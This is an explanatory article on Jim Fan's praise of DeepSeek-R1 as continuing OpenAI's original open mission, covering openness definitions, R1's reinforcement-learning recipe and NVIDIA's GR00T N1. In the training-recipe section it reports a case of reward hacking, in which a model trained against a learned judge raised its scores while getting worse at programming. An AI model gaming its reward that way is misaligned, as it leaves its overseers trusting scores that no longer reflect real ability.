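# Jim Fan on DeepSeek-R1, Open Models and OpenAI's Original Mission

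## What Jim Fan wrote, and what OpenAI had promised

Jim Fan is an AI researcher at NVIDIA, the American company whose chips most developers use to train large AI models. On 20 January 2025, he wrote on the social network X that a non-US company was keeping OpenAI's original mission alive. He meant DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, which had that day released DeepSeek-R1 for anyone to download. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, sold access to a comparable model, o1, but did not release it or most details of its training.

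The remark touches on an old dispute over how developers should release AI. Supporters of open release expect it to speed up research, spread the benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Critics point out that a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and that some of those people may use it to do harm. Four days later Fan explicitly took a side, arguing that AI's future is democratization, not control by a "safety panel". His 20 January post makes a narrower, partly historical claim about what OpenAI set out to do and who is doing it now.

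### Fan and his post

Fan earned his doctorate at Stanford under the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li. His NVIDIA staff page, *Linxi "Jim" Fan*, lists OpenAI among several research internships. A 2026 speaker biography from the RAISE Summit conference lists him as director and distinguished research scientist. He co-leads NVIDIA's GEAR (Generalist Embodied Agent Research) lab, which builds AI for robots and for characters in virtual worlds, including the GR00T models for humanoid robots.

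Fan interned at OpenAI when it was giving away much of what it made, such as Gym, its free toolkit for testing learning agents. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Jim Fan on Nvidia’s Embodied AI Lab and Jensen Huang’s Prediction*, he recalled joining in the summer of 2016, about half a year after OpenAI's launch, with Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever as mentors. He worked on World of Bits, an attempt to build an agent that reads the pixels on a computer screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. The host said she thought he had been OpenAI's first intern, and he did not correct her. SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Jim Fan's profile on X* also describes him as the first intern, but the copy of his own short biography there does not.

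In the post, Fan described the original mission as "truly open, frontier research that empowers all", and said it made no sense that a foreign company was carrying it on. He said DeepSeek had released a batch of models and disclosed its training secrets. He contrasted this with making an impression through rumours and code names for secret projects, a fairly clear dig at OpenAI.

Fan was responding to DeepSeek's release of R1. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* lists the release's contents as R1 under the permissive MIT licence, a related experimental model named R1-Zero, a set of smaller models fine-tuned on data from R1, and a technical report on the training. DeepSeek had already joked about its rival's name in its announcement, which, as Futurism noted, celebrated pushing the boundaries of "open AI".

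Much of the post concerns technique. Fan was struck that DeepSeek had trained a model by reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model towards those of its outputs that earn higher rewards, without first showing it worked examples. He compared this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess with no human games to imitate. DeepSeek computed the rewards by fixed rules, which are harder to trick than a second model trained to act as judge. As training went on, the model spent longer reasoning, though nobody had programmed it to, and began to re-examine its own steps. Fan also highlighted GRPO, DeepSeek's own RL method, which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. It therefore doesn't need the extra network that a standard method uses to estimate rewards.

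The AlphaZero comparison fits only R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1 on a small amount of example data before the RL to fix poor readability and a tendency to mix languages, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *On DeepSeek's r1*.

Fan had already praised DeepSeek in December 2024, when it published DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model on which it then built R1. He wrote that scarce resources had forced the company to be inventive, and that strong open models push commercial developers to move faster. V3 looked less sudden to people who had followed the research on mixture-of-experts models, which are made of many sub-networks, only a few of which work on any given piece of text. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces this design from Google's GShard in 2020 to Mixtral and DeepSeek's own paper on it, both in January 2024. In his January 2025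 post, Fan went beyond engineering and competition to bring up OpenAI's mission.

### What "open" can mean

Fan wrote that DeepSeek "open-sources" its models, and most journalists used the same word. They did not all mean the same thing by it, so three terms need to be distinguished.

Open weights is the loosest of the three terms. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run its learned parameters, the numbers set during training, whether or not its data and training code are public. Open-source AI is stricter. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system, and that its parameters, its code and enough information about its data to build a similar system are available. Open research means publishing methods and results in enough detail for others to check and reuse them, with or without the weights. OpenAI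 described GPT-3 in a long paper in 2020 without releasing the weights, and many companies have since released weights while saying almost nothing about how they made the models.

Releases are easier to compare one part at a time. The list below has seven parts, and all the later comparisons use it.

| Part of the release | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on their own machines, adapt it, examine its inner workings |
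| Licence | Know which uses, changes and resale the developer permits |
| Code to run the model | Load the weights and get answers as the developer intended |
| Training code | Repeat the training procedure or change it |
| Training data | Rebuild the model; search the data for private, copyrighted or test material |
| Description of method | Write a new implementation of the technique |
| Evaluation | Rerun the tests and check the published scores |

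Fan's claim that the research "empowers all" depends mostly on the weights, the licence and the code to run the model, since few people could afford to repeat the training anyway. His claim that DeepSeek gave away its training secrets depends on the training code, the data and the description of the method.

### Openness in OpenAI's founding documents

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI in a short text on 11 December 2015. They wrote that its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to generate a financial return. Further down, in describing how the lab would work, they said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world.

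The certificate of incorporation, which the founders had filed in Delaware three days earlier, gives Fan better support. Its purpose clause covers funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and commits the corporation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This makes openness one of the organisation's legal purposes, although "seek to" and "when applicable" weaken the commitment considerably.

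The founders made bolder claims to the press. Elon Musk, then co-chair with Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was to empower as many people as possible to have it, so that no small group could hold the power alone. This is close to Fan's wording, but Musk was also presenting wide access as a safety measure.

Within days the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked that argument in an essay, *Should AI Be Open?*. He argued that if AI improved very fast, and if safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, publishing everything would help whichever careless or malicious group had the most hardware. Sutskever answered the essay on 2 January 2016 in an email to Musk, Altman and Brockman. He largely accepted the worry and wrote that it would make sense for the lab to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the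 "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term because it helped recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

By the time Fan arrived that summer, one of his two mentors had already told the other founders that the openness was temporary. An intern had no reason to know this, and the public couldn't read the email until March 2024, when OpenAI published it in response to a lawsuit from Musk.

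OpenAI's public statements changed in the same direction, but more slowly. In its tax return for 2016, OpenAI ended the description of its mission by saying that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly along the way. The return for 2018 does not include that sentence. The Charter of April 2018 defines the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In the Charter, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

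### Which mission Fan's sentence needs

These documents support two readings of OpenAI's original mission. In the first, openness was the mission, or an essential part of it, and OpenAI existed to make the most advanced research available to everyone. In the second, the mission was broad benefit, and openness was a means the founders would use as long as it served that goal.

Fan's claim depends on openness being the mission. He described the mission as open research and saw DeepSeek as continuing it because DeepSeek published. If openness was only a means to benefit humanity, publishing a model does not by itself continue the mission. Fan would also have to show that releasing R1 leaves humanity better off than holding it back would have, and he did not argue that on 20 January.

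Most of the evidence suggests that openness was a means and not the goal itself. The announcement and the Charter both present benefit as the goal and publication as one of the methods, and the email makes clear that Sutskever saw openness the same way. The purpose clause, the 2016 tax return, Musk's interview and OpenAI's name support the opposite reading, and all of them were more public than the email. A founder's private reservations do not cancel what an organisation tells its recruits and donors. Fan's claim holds up well as a description of what OpenAI publicly offered and did in its first years, but as a statement of its ultimate goal it is wrong, or at least leaves out the more important half.

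Fan's comparison also leaves out that OpenAI's 2015 announcement tied benefiting humanity to being a non-profit, which DeepSeek has never been. Futurism pointed out that DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his reasons for openness to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024, saying that the advantage from secrecy was temporary and that publishing earned a company respect and attracted talent. Sutskever's reason for short-term openness had also been recruitment. DeepSeek in 2025 may resemble OpenAI in 2016 more closely than Fan intended, which raises the question of whether DeepSeek's openness will last any longer than OpenAI's did.

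### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI became less open in stages. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. It offered GPT-3 only as an online service. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it declined to give the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation or data, citing both competition and safety.

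R1 prompted an admission from Sam Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after Fan's post, a participant in a Reddit question session asked him whether the company would consider publishing some of its research. Altman was in favour, and said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness, as AFP reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not the highest priority. He did not say that OpenAI had broken a promise, but his remark suggests that he had some reservations about how closed the company had become.

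By the spring OpenAI was planning an open-weight model, and in April Fortune (2025) gave commercial reasons for the plan. A bank may not want customer data to leave its own computers, and a manufacturer may want AI in factory equipment with no internet connection. Neither can use a model that runs only on OpenAI's servers.

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. On the seven-part list, they do well on what people need to use a model and poorly on what they need to reproduce one. OpenAI published the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with code to run them and a set of evaluations. It did not release the training data or training code, and it described the method only in outline. These were also not its best models. By OpenAI's account, the larger one roughly matched o4-mini, a small reasoning model from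 that April. Two days after releasing the open models, OpenAI launched GPT-5, its new flagship, as a closed product. In October it added gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort content according to a written policy. All of these gpt-oss releases count as open weights, but little of this is the open frontier research that Fan described.

That October, OpenAI's commercial arm also became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and a stake of about 26 per cent. The stated purpose is still that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and it contains no commitment to publish.

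Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, had by then taken the question to court. He sued in early 2024, dropped the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August, accusing OpenAI of abandoning the purpose for which he had given it money. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the change of structure while the case proceeded. The suit put many of the founders' early emails on the public record. They are more useful than the legal claims for judging Fan's sentence, because they bear on what the founders meant by "open". The court has to decide whether early assurances bound OpenAI to a donor and whether the donor sued in time.

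### Reactions to the comparison

Others saw the same irony as Fan. Sharon Goldman interviewed several of them for Fortune a week after the release, in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*. Reuven Cohen, a developer and consultant in Toronto, called OpenAI "by far, the most closed in every way possible". William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, which sells tools for training and running open models, thought the United States would probably have been further ahead if OpenAI had not "gone dark" after ChatGPT. But he also thought that if it had stayed open, China would be just as far along and OpenAI would not have grown as big. That effect on growth gives OpenAI a commercial motive for secrecy, unrelated to the safety concerns in the Charter.

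Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of OpenAI, praised the R1 paper in HeraldNet's *Comment* as more transparent than anything he had seen from OpenAI since GPT-3. His comparison is easier to check than Fan's because it concerns only the companies' papers, not their missions. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* compared the companies' staffing, noting that DeepSeek had roughly 150 engineers, that OpenAI had a staff of about 150 in 2020, and that both preferred very young and gifted hires.

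Joshua Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital is a major investor in OpenAI, criticised supposedly "pro America" technologists for publicly backing a Chinese model whose developer, he wrote, had trained it with the help of the best American ones. Fortune (2025) quoted his post on 28 January. The first of his two complaints, about loyalty, does not rebut Fan's claim, because Fan's whole point was that the company doing the publishing was not American. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the usual answer to that complaint the same week, saying that people should read R1 as open models overtaking closed ones, not as China overtaking the United States.

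The complaint about R1's origins is more serious. Goldman also reported indications that DeepSeek had used o1's outputs to start R1's training in reasoning. If so, some of what DeepSeek gave away came from OpenAI's closed work, and DeepSeek was not carrying on OpenAI's original mission entirely on its own, though its release would be no less open.

Kushner had money in OpenAI, and Fan's employer, NVIDIA, also had a commercial interest, though in January 2025 it was not obvious whether R1 would help or hurt the company. NVIDIA's shares fell sharply on 27 January because investors took R1 to mean that developers would need fewer chips. By March 2026 the company had decided to use open models to sell hardware. Amanda Liang reported in *How Nvidia is leveraging DeepSeek R1 surge to cement hardware–model domination* that it had announced a five-year, $26 billion investment in them. Fan says on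 his X account that the views he gives there are his own.

The economist Cecilia Rikap of University College London doubted that open release does much for "all". Futurism quoted her view that Amazon, Google and Meta publish some pieces of a puzzle, collect free improvements from outsiders and keep secret the pieces that make the whole valuable. She was speaking of American companies, but Futurism thought the point also applied to DeepSeek and its hedge-fund owner.

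Mowshowitz disagreed with Fan about the training secrets, writing that, "Contra Jim Fan", the R1 paper left one thing out. He quoted a commenter, 1a3orn, who had found almost nothing in it about the RL environments, meaning the tasks and checks DeepSeek used to train the model.

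## How open DeepSeek-R1 was

DeepSeek released nearly everything a person needs to run R1 and described the training at length, but it withheld the training data and training code, as well as the RL environments that 1a3orn missed. It added some of the missing training details in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement.

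| Part of the release | January 2025 | Added with the Nature version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models | Nothing further |
| Licence | MIT | Nothing further |
| Code to run the model | Yes | Worked instructions |
| Training code | No | No |
| Training data | No | A sample, and the size and type of each dataset |
| Description of method | Every training stage, and two failed approaches | Settings, prompts, costs and how DeepSeek built the data |
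| Evaluation | Scores on public tests | Example prompts and scoring rules, safety tests |

The six smaller models range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. It trained existing open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples it had assembled while building R1.

These small models are much of what justifies Fan's phrase "empowers all". The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's sample instructions for running it are written for 16 NVIDIA H800 data-centre chips. Hobbyists found cheaper ways to run it. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Mowshowitz quoted a developer who ran a compressed copy on two high-end Apple machines faster than a person can read. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary laptop. It solved 28.9 per cent of the problems on AIME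 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, against 9.3 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and resell the model. DeepSeek also explicitly allows people to train other models on R1's outputs, whereas OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to build a competitor. The two distilled models based on Llama still carry Meta's more restrictive licence.

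Users can also read R1's whole chain of reasoning, a form of openness that the seven-part list does not cover. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary. Mowshowitz thought the visible reasoning was the best thing about R1 and often found it more useful than the answer.

### The published recipe

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a version of V3 that had learned only to predict text. To make R1-Zero, they gave this model problems with checkable answers and a template that put reasoning before the final answer, but no worked solutions.

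Two rules set the reward. One checked whether the answer was right, by comparing it with a reference answer or by running the model's code against test cases. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. The team chose fixed rules to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without getting better at the task. DeepSeek later reported that this had happened in its own work when it used a second trained model to score helpfulness. The scores kept rising while the first model got worse at programming problems.

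GRPO turns these rewards into a training signal. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. Each answer then gets an advantage, a number that measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model gets right sometimes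 but not always.

GRPO keeps training stable by limiting how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of an answer, and by penalising the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version from time to time, so the model could still change a great deal over thousands of steps.

The extra network that GRPO avoids is usually about as large as the model itself. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the standard method, needs that network. DeepSeek compared the two methods on a smaller model, and PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore saving computation and tuning, and other labs could have reached similar results without it.

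DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages, again starting from V3-Base:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand long, readable examples of reasoning, the "cold-start" data. It made many of these by filtering R1-Zero's correct answers and having V3 and human annotators rewrite them.
2. It ran RL on reasoning problems, as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and trained V3-Base afresh on the whole set.
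4. It ran a last round of RL on all kinds of request, using rules for reasoning problems and learned judges for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The cold start raised the score on a test of following instructions from R1-Zero's 46.6 to 71.7, but it lowered the AIME score from 77.9 to 59.0, and the later stages had to recover the loss. In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek said it added this stage mainly to improve the product. Users preferred reasoning in the first person, and the team warned that this style could lead them to place unwarranted trust in the model.

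### Scores against o1

Fan called the research "frontier", and R1's AIME results are the best evidence for that. V3-Base solved 15.6 per cent of the problems before reinforcement learning. The preprint and the Nature version give different figures for R1-Zero.

| Model | AIME 2024, preprint | AIME 2024, Nature version |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| OpenAI o1 (December 2024 version) | 79.2% | 79.2% |

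On the revised figures, R1's extra stages added less than two points, down from almost nine in the preprint, so nearly all of R1's ability at this kind of mathematics could come from RL alone. R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, by 88.1 per cent to 78.8. The extra stages helped much more with open-ended requests, raising the score on ArenaHard, which tests them, from 53.6 to 92.3.

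R1's lead over o1 on AIME, 0.6 percentage points, means very little because it is about a fifth of one problem on a 30-problem test. DeepSeek also took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, since it could not easily use the model from mainland China. In the same comparison, o1 led by 75.7 to 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 47.0 to 30.1 on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. Mowshowitz judged R1 a notch below o1 in quality, though about 30 times cheaper per unit of text. Calling R1 a frontier model is fair for mathematics and competitive programming but generous for general knowledge.

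### What the training cost

In the Nature supplement, DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at $294,000. It calculated this from 147,000 hours of H800 time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000.

The largest cost missing from the $294,000 is the base model, on which DeepSeek had spent about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The figure also leaves out salaries and the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with other chips. It is useful to a lab that already has a strong base model and knows what to do, but it is far less than DeepSeek spent to get to that point.

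### Missing parts, and what outsiders rebuilt

1a3orn's objection was a good one in January, because the choice of problems matters a great deal in RL. DeepSeek has since answered much of it in the Nature supplement, which lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 66,000 general requests. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably.

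The supplement also details how DeepSeek built some of its tests. For the cold-start data, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their test cases. It had an older DeepSeek model write programs to generate test cases, threw out any that a known correct solution failed, and kept those that caught known wrong solutions. A competent team could copy this procedure but would have to build its own collection of problems, since DeepSeek released only a sample of its data.

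DeepSeek also did not release the code that ran the training. In February 2025 it published several of the underlying tools, including software for moving data between chips and for splitting a model across them, but not the full RL system. R1 therefore has open weights and is largely open research, but it does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

These gaps matter less if other people could make the method work without the missing parts. Within days of the release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues applied the R1-Zero approach to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their model, with only three billion parameters, learned to search for solutions and check them, and the computing cost under $30.

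Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, began a larger effort that January, called Open-R1, to rebuild the missing data and code in public. The team first used R1 to generate reasoning examples, which the licence allows, and released 220,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. By May 2025 it had published a larger dataset and a seven-billion-parameter model that roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

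These projects are good evidence that DeepSeek disclosed a working method, but weaker evidence that anyone could rebuild R1. Countdown is a narrow game, and Open-R1's best-known results came from training models on R1's outputs, which requires R1 to exist already. DeepSeek's own tests suggest that model size matters too. Its early attempts at RL on 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful gain on AIME. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0 per cent after more than 10,000 steps of RL, while the same base model reached 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek trained it on examples generated by R1 instead. For most people, the released weights were therefore more useful than the published method.

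Publishing the recipe also let others find fault with it. In March 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues in Singapore made two points that outsiders could not have made about o1. They showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. For example, if one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87, compared with +1.73 if one in four is right. They also found that V3-Base already produced some of the self-checking that readers had credited to RL.

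### Whether R1 drew on OpenAI's outputs

In January 2025, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek responded during Nature's review. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that the base model had been trained on AI-generated text from the web. According to the supplement, some of the web pages contained a "significant number" of answers from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek had not intentionally added synthetic OpenAI data in the final phase of V3's pre-training.

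DeepSeek also reported an experiment in which it ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI first released o1, so it could not have picked up o1's reasoning from the web. After RL, the model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. This is strong evidence that RL can produce reasoning without o1's outputs, but it does not show what DeepSeek trained R1 on.

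Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper and worked on Open-R1, could not be completely sure, but thought that copying was an unnecessary explanation given other labs' replications. There is less doubt about R1-Zero, which had no worked examples after its base training, than about R1, whose fine-tuning data remains private. DeepSeek could do most to settle the question by publishing that data.

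The dispute has since widened beyond R1. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. That defence is not a denial that copying took place. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The accusation concerns later models, so it does not show how DeepSeek trained R1.

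### Political filtering

R1 refuses or deflects many questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In January 2025, journalists found that DeepSeek's app would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The app sometimes began to answer a question on a sensitive topic and then deleted the answer.

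That deletion came from a filter around the model, which people who download R1 do not get. Other refusals are trained into the weights, and DeepSeek's own results show signs of them. R1 scored 63.7 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, below V3's 68.0. Guo and colleagues attributed the drop to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after its safety training, and estimated that it would otherwise have scored above 70. They did not say which questions it refused. DeepSeek has not published the 12,000 prompts it used to train for harmlessness, so outsiders have to find the forbidden topics by trial and error.

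Outside developers can, however, retrain R1 to change its behavior. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version retrained to answer questions the original would not discuss, using examples collected on about 300 censored topics. Perplexity reported that, in its own tests, the new version answered these questions without losing reasoning ability. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same to o1. The filtering in R1 counts against Fan's phrase "truly open" if openness includes being frank about what a model will not discuss, but R1 1776 is also the clearest example of open weights letting users overrule the developer.

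### DeepSeek's releases since R1

DeepSeek has kept releasing its main models. On 24 April 2026 it published previews of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller V4-Flash. In *DeepSeek V4*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that both carry the standard MIT licence and said he thought Pro was the largest open-weight model yet. DeepSeek also published a technical paper with details of the training data, distillation and hardware, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

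V4 was less clearly at the frontier than R1 had been. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the leading closed models by about three to six months, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'*.

That August, DeepSeek first released an update to V4-Pro only as a paid online service. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, Willison (2026) could not at first confirm that the weights would follow, but soon added that they had been released. In October, DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

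*Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry proposed that companies seek approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although open-source technology would be approved automatically. It also describes a US order that excludes DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek set conditions for releasing its models in a 12-page policy on systemic risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company restated its commitment to open weights but will now approve a model's online service and its downloadable weights separately. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek will compare each model with the strongest open and closed models in each of these areas. It will test planned open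 releases again with the online service's safeguards switched off, since people who download the weights won't have those safeguards. The Beijing News reported that an internal ethics committee must approve the weights of any model that reaches the second of three risk levels.

DeepSeek has stayed about as open as it was with R1, using the same licence and still publishing its methods. But it no longer treats releasing weights as automatic. Under the new policy, it could sell access to its best model and keep the weights private, as OpenAI does with its flagship models.

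## GR00T N1 and Fan's own open releases

In his post of 24 January 2025, Fan urged AI developers to open source as much as they could. He had already been releasing his own work openly for years. In 2022 he and his colleagues released MineDojo, a set of several thousand tasks in the video game Minecraft for training and testing AI agents. They published the software, a trained model, and an index of online videos, wiki pages and forum posts about the game. In 2023 he helped supervise Voyager, an agent that explored Minecraft by writing short programs and saving the ones that worked. The team published Voyager's code under the MIT licence, but the agent wrote its programs with GPT-4, a closed model, so users had to pay OpenAI for access.

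NVIDIA released GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots, in March 2025. The model is a harder test of Fan's advice because NVIDIA hopes to make money from robotics. Its paper, NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), lists Fan and Yuke Zhu, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, as research leads.

### From camera image to motor command

N1 is a vision-language-action model. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the red apple and place it in the basket", and outputs robot movements. It has 2.2 billion parameters, 1.34 billion of them in the vision-language module that interprets the scene.

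1. The robot's head camera takes a picture, and an image encoder turns it into 64 tokens, each a list of numbers.
2. A language model processes these tokens together with the words of the instruction. N1 uses the results from the model's 12th layer, because the team found that a middle layer was faster and led to more successful movements than the last one.
3. A small network, specific to that type of robot, encodes the current positions of its joints.
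4. A diffusion transformer, a network that turns random noise into a usable output in several steps, combines all this information and plans the next 16 movements.
5. Another small network converts the plan into commands for that robot's motors.

The whole calculation takes about 64 milliseconds on an NVIDIA L40 chip. The robot then takes another picture and repeats the process.

To train the diffusion transformer, the team mixed recorded movements with random noise:

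noised movement = τ × true movement + (1 − τ) × noise

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true movement). The network learns to predict the true movement minus the noise. To control a robot, it starts from noise and takes four equal steps in the predicted direction. If the right value for one joint is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the difference is 1.2, and a perfect prediction adds 0.3 at each step, taking the value from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and then 0.8. The paper's training formula instead subtracts the true movement from the noise, which is inconsistent with its rule for taking the steps and is probably a mistake.

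### Training data and results

Language models can learn from the web, but there is no comparable store of robot movements, so the team combined four kinds of data for N1's main training.

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 3,289 | 39% |
| Video of people, filmed from their point of view | 2,517 | 30% |
| Simulated robots | 1,743 | 21% |
| AI-generated robot video | 827 | 10% |

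Video of people contains no motor commands, so the team trained another model to compare each frame with a later one and compress the change into a code, which they used in place of the missing action. Similar changes got similar codes, whether a person's arm or a robot's arm moved.

For the generated video, the team fine-tuned video models on 88 hours of recordings in which people remotely controlled a Fourier GR-1 humanoid. The models produced scenes of the robot following new instructions, and a commercial AI model filtered out videos that did not match the instructions. For the simulated data, software cut a few dozen human demonstrations into pieces and recombined the pieces for objects in new positions. This produced 780,000 simulated demonstrations in 11 hours, including data for later fine-tuning.

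The team then fine-tuned N1 for particular tasks and compared it with two imitation-learning methods trained from scratch. In simulation, each model had 100 demonstrations per task. On the real GR-1, the team tested the models on 13 tasks, such as moving objects between containers, closing drawers and handing a cylinder to another robot. It collected between 15 minutes and three hours of demonstrations per task, and also trained the models on only a tenth of them. The table compares N1 with Diffusion Policy, the stronger of the two baselines overall.

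| Average success rate | Diffusion Policy | GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated kitchen, 24 tasks | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| Simulated two-armed robots, 9 tasks | 56.1% | 66.5% |
| Simulated GR-1, 24 tasks | 32.7% | 50.0% |
| Real GR-1, a tenth of the data | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Real GR-1, all the data | 46.4% | 76.8% |

With a tenth of the data, N1 came within four points of Diffusion Policy's score with the full dataset. This matters for Fan's argument about access because a small lab can collect a few minutes of demonstrations much more easily than a few hours.

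The evidence has weaknesses. Most of the real tasks had only ten trials each, with partial credit for incomplete attempts. The paper's appendix gives lower scores for the nine two-armed tasks, 58.5 per cent for N1 and 46.9 for Diffusion Policy, though the gap between them is about the same. More importantly, neither baseline had any pre-training, so the results show that N1's pre-training helped, but not that N1 was better than other pre-trained robot models, such as π0 from the start-up Physical Intelligence.

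N1 also lost an ability through fine-tuning. Before, it could pick up an apple with its left hand, pass it to the right and put it in the basket, but it could no longer do this after fine-tuning on demonstrations that used only the right hand.

### How open N1 was

| Part of the release | GR00T N1, March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the code; NVIDIA's own, research-only licence for the weights |
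| Code to run the model | Yes |
| Training code | For fine-tuning |
| Training data | Simulated data; most of the rest was already public |
| Description of method | Detailed, including training settings |
| Evaluation | Scores for each task, and the simulated tests themselves |

The paper describes the training data as publicly available, which is mostly right. About 68 per cent of the hours came from datasets that other groups had already published. The dataset NVIDIA linked to the weights is simulated, and simulated data makes up at most another 21 per cent. The remaining 11 per cent is GR-1 recordings and video generated from them, which an outsider would find hardest to replace.

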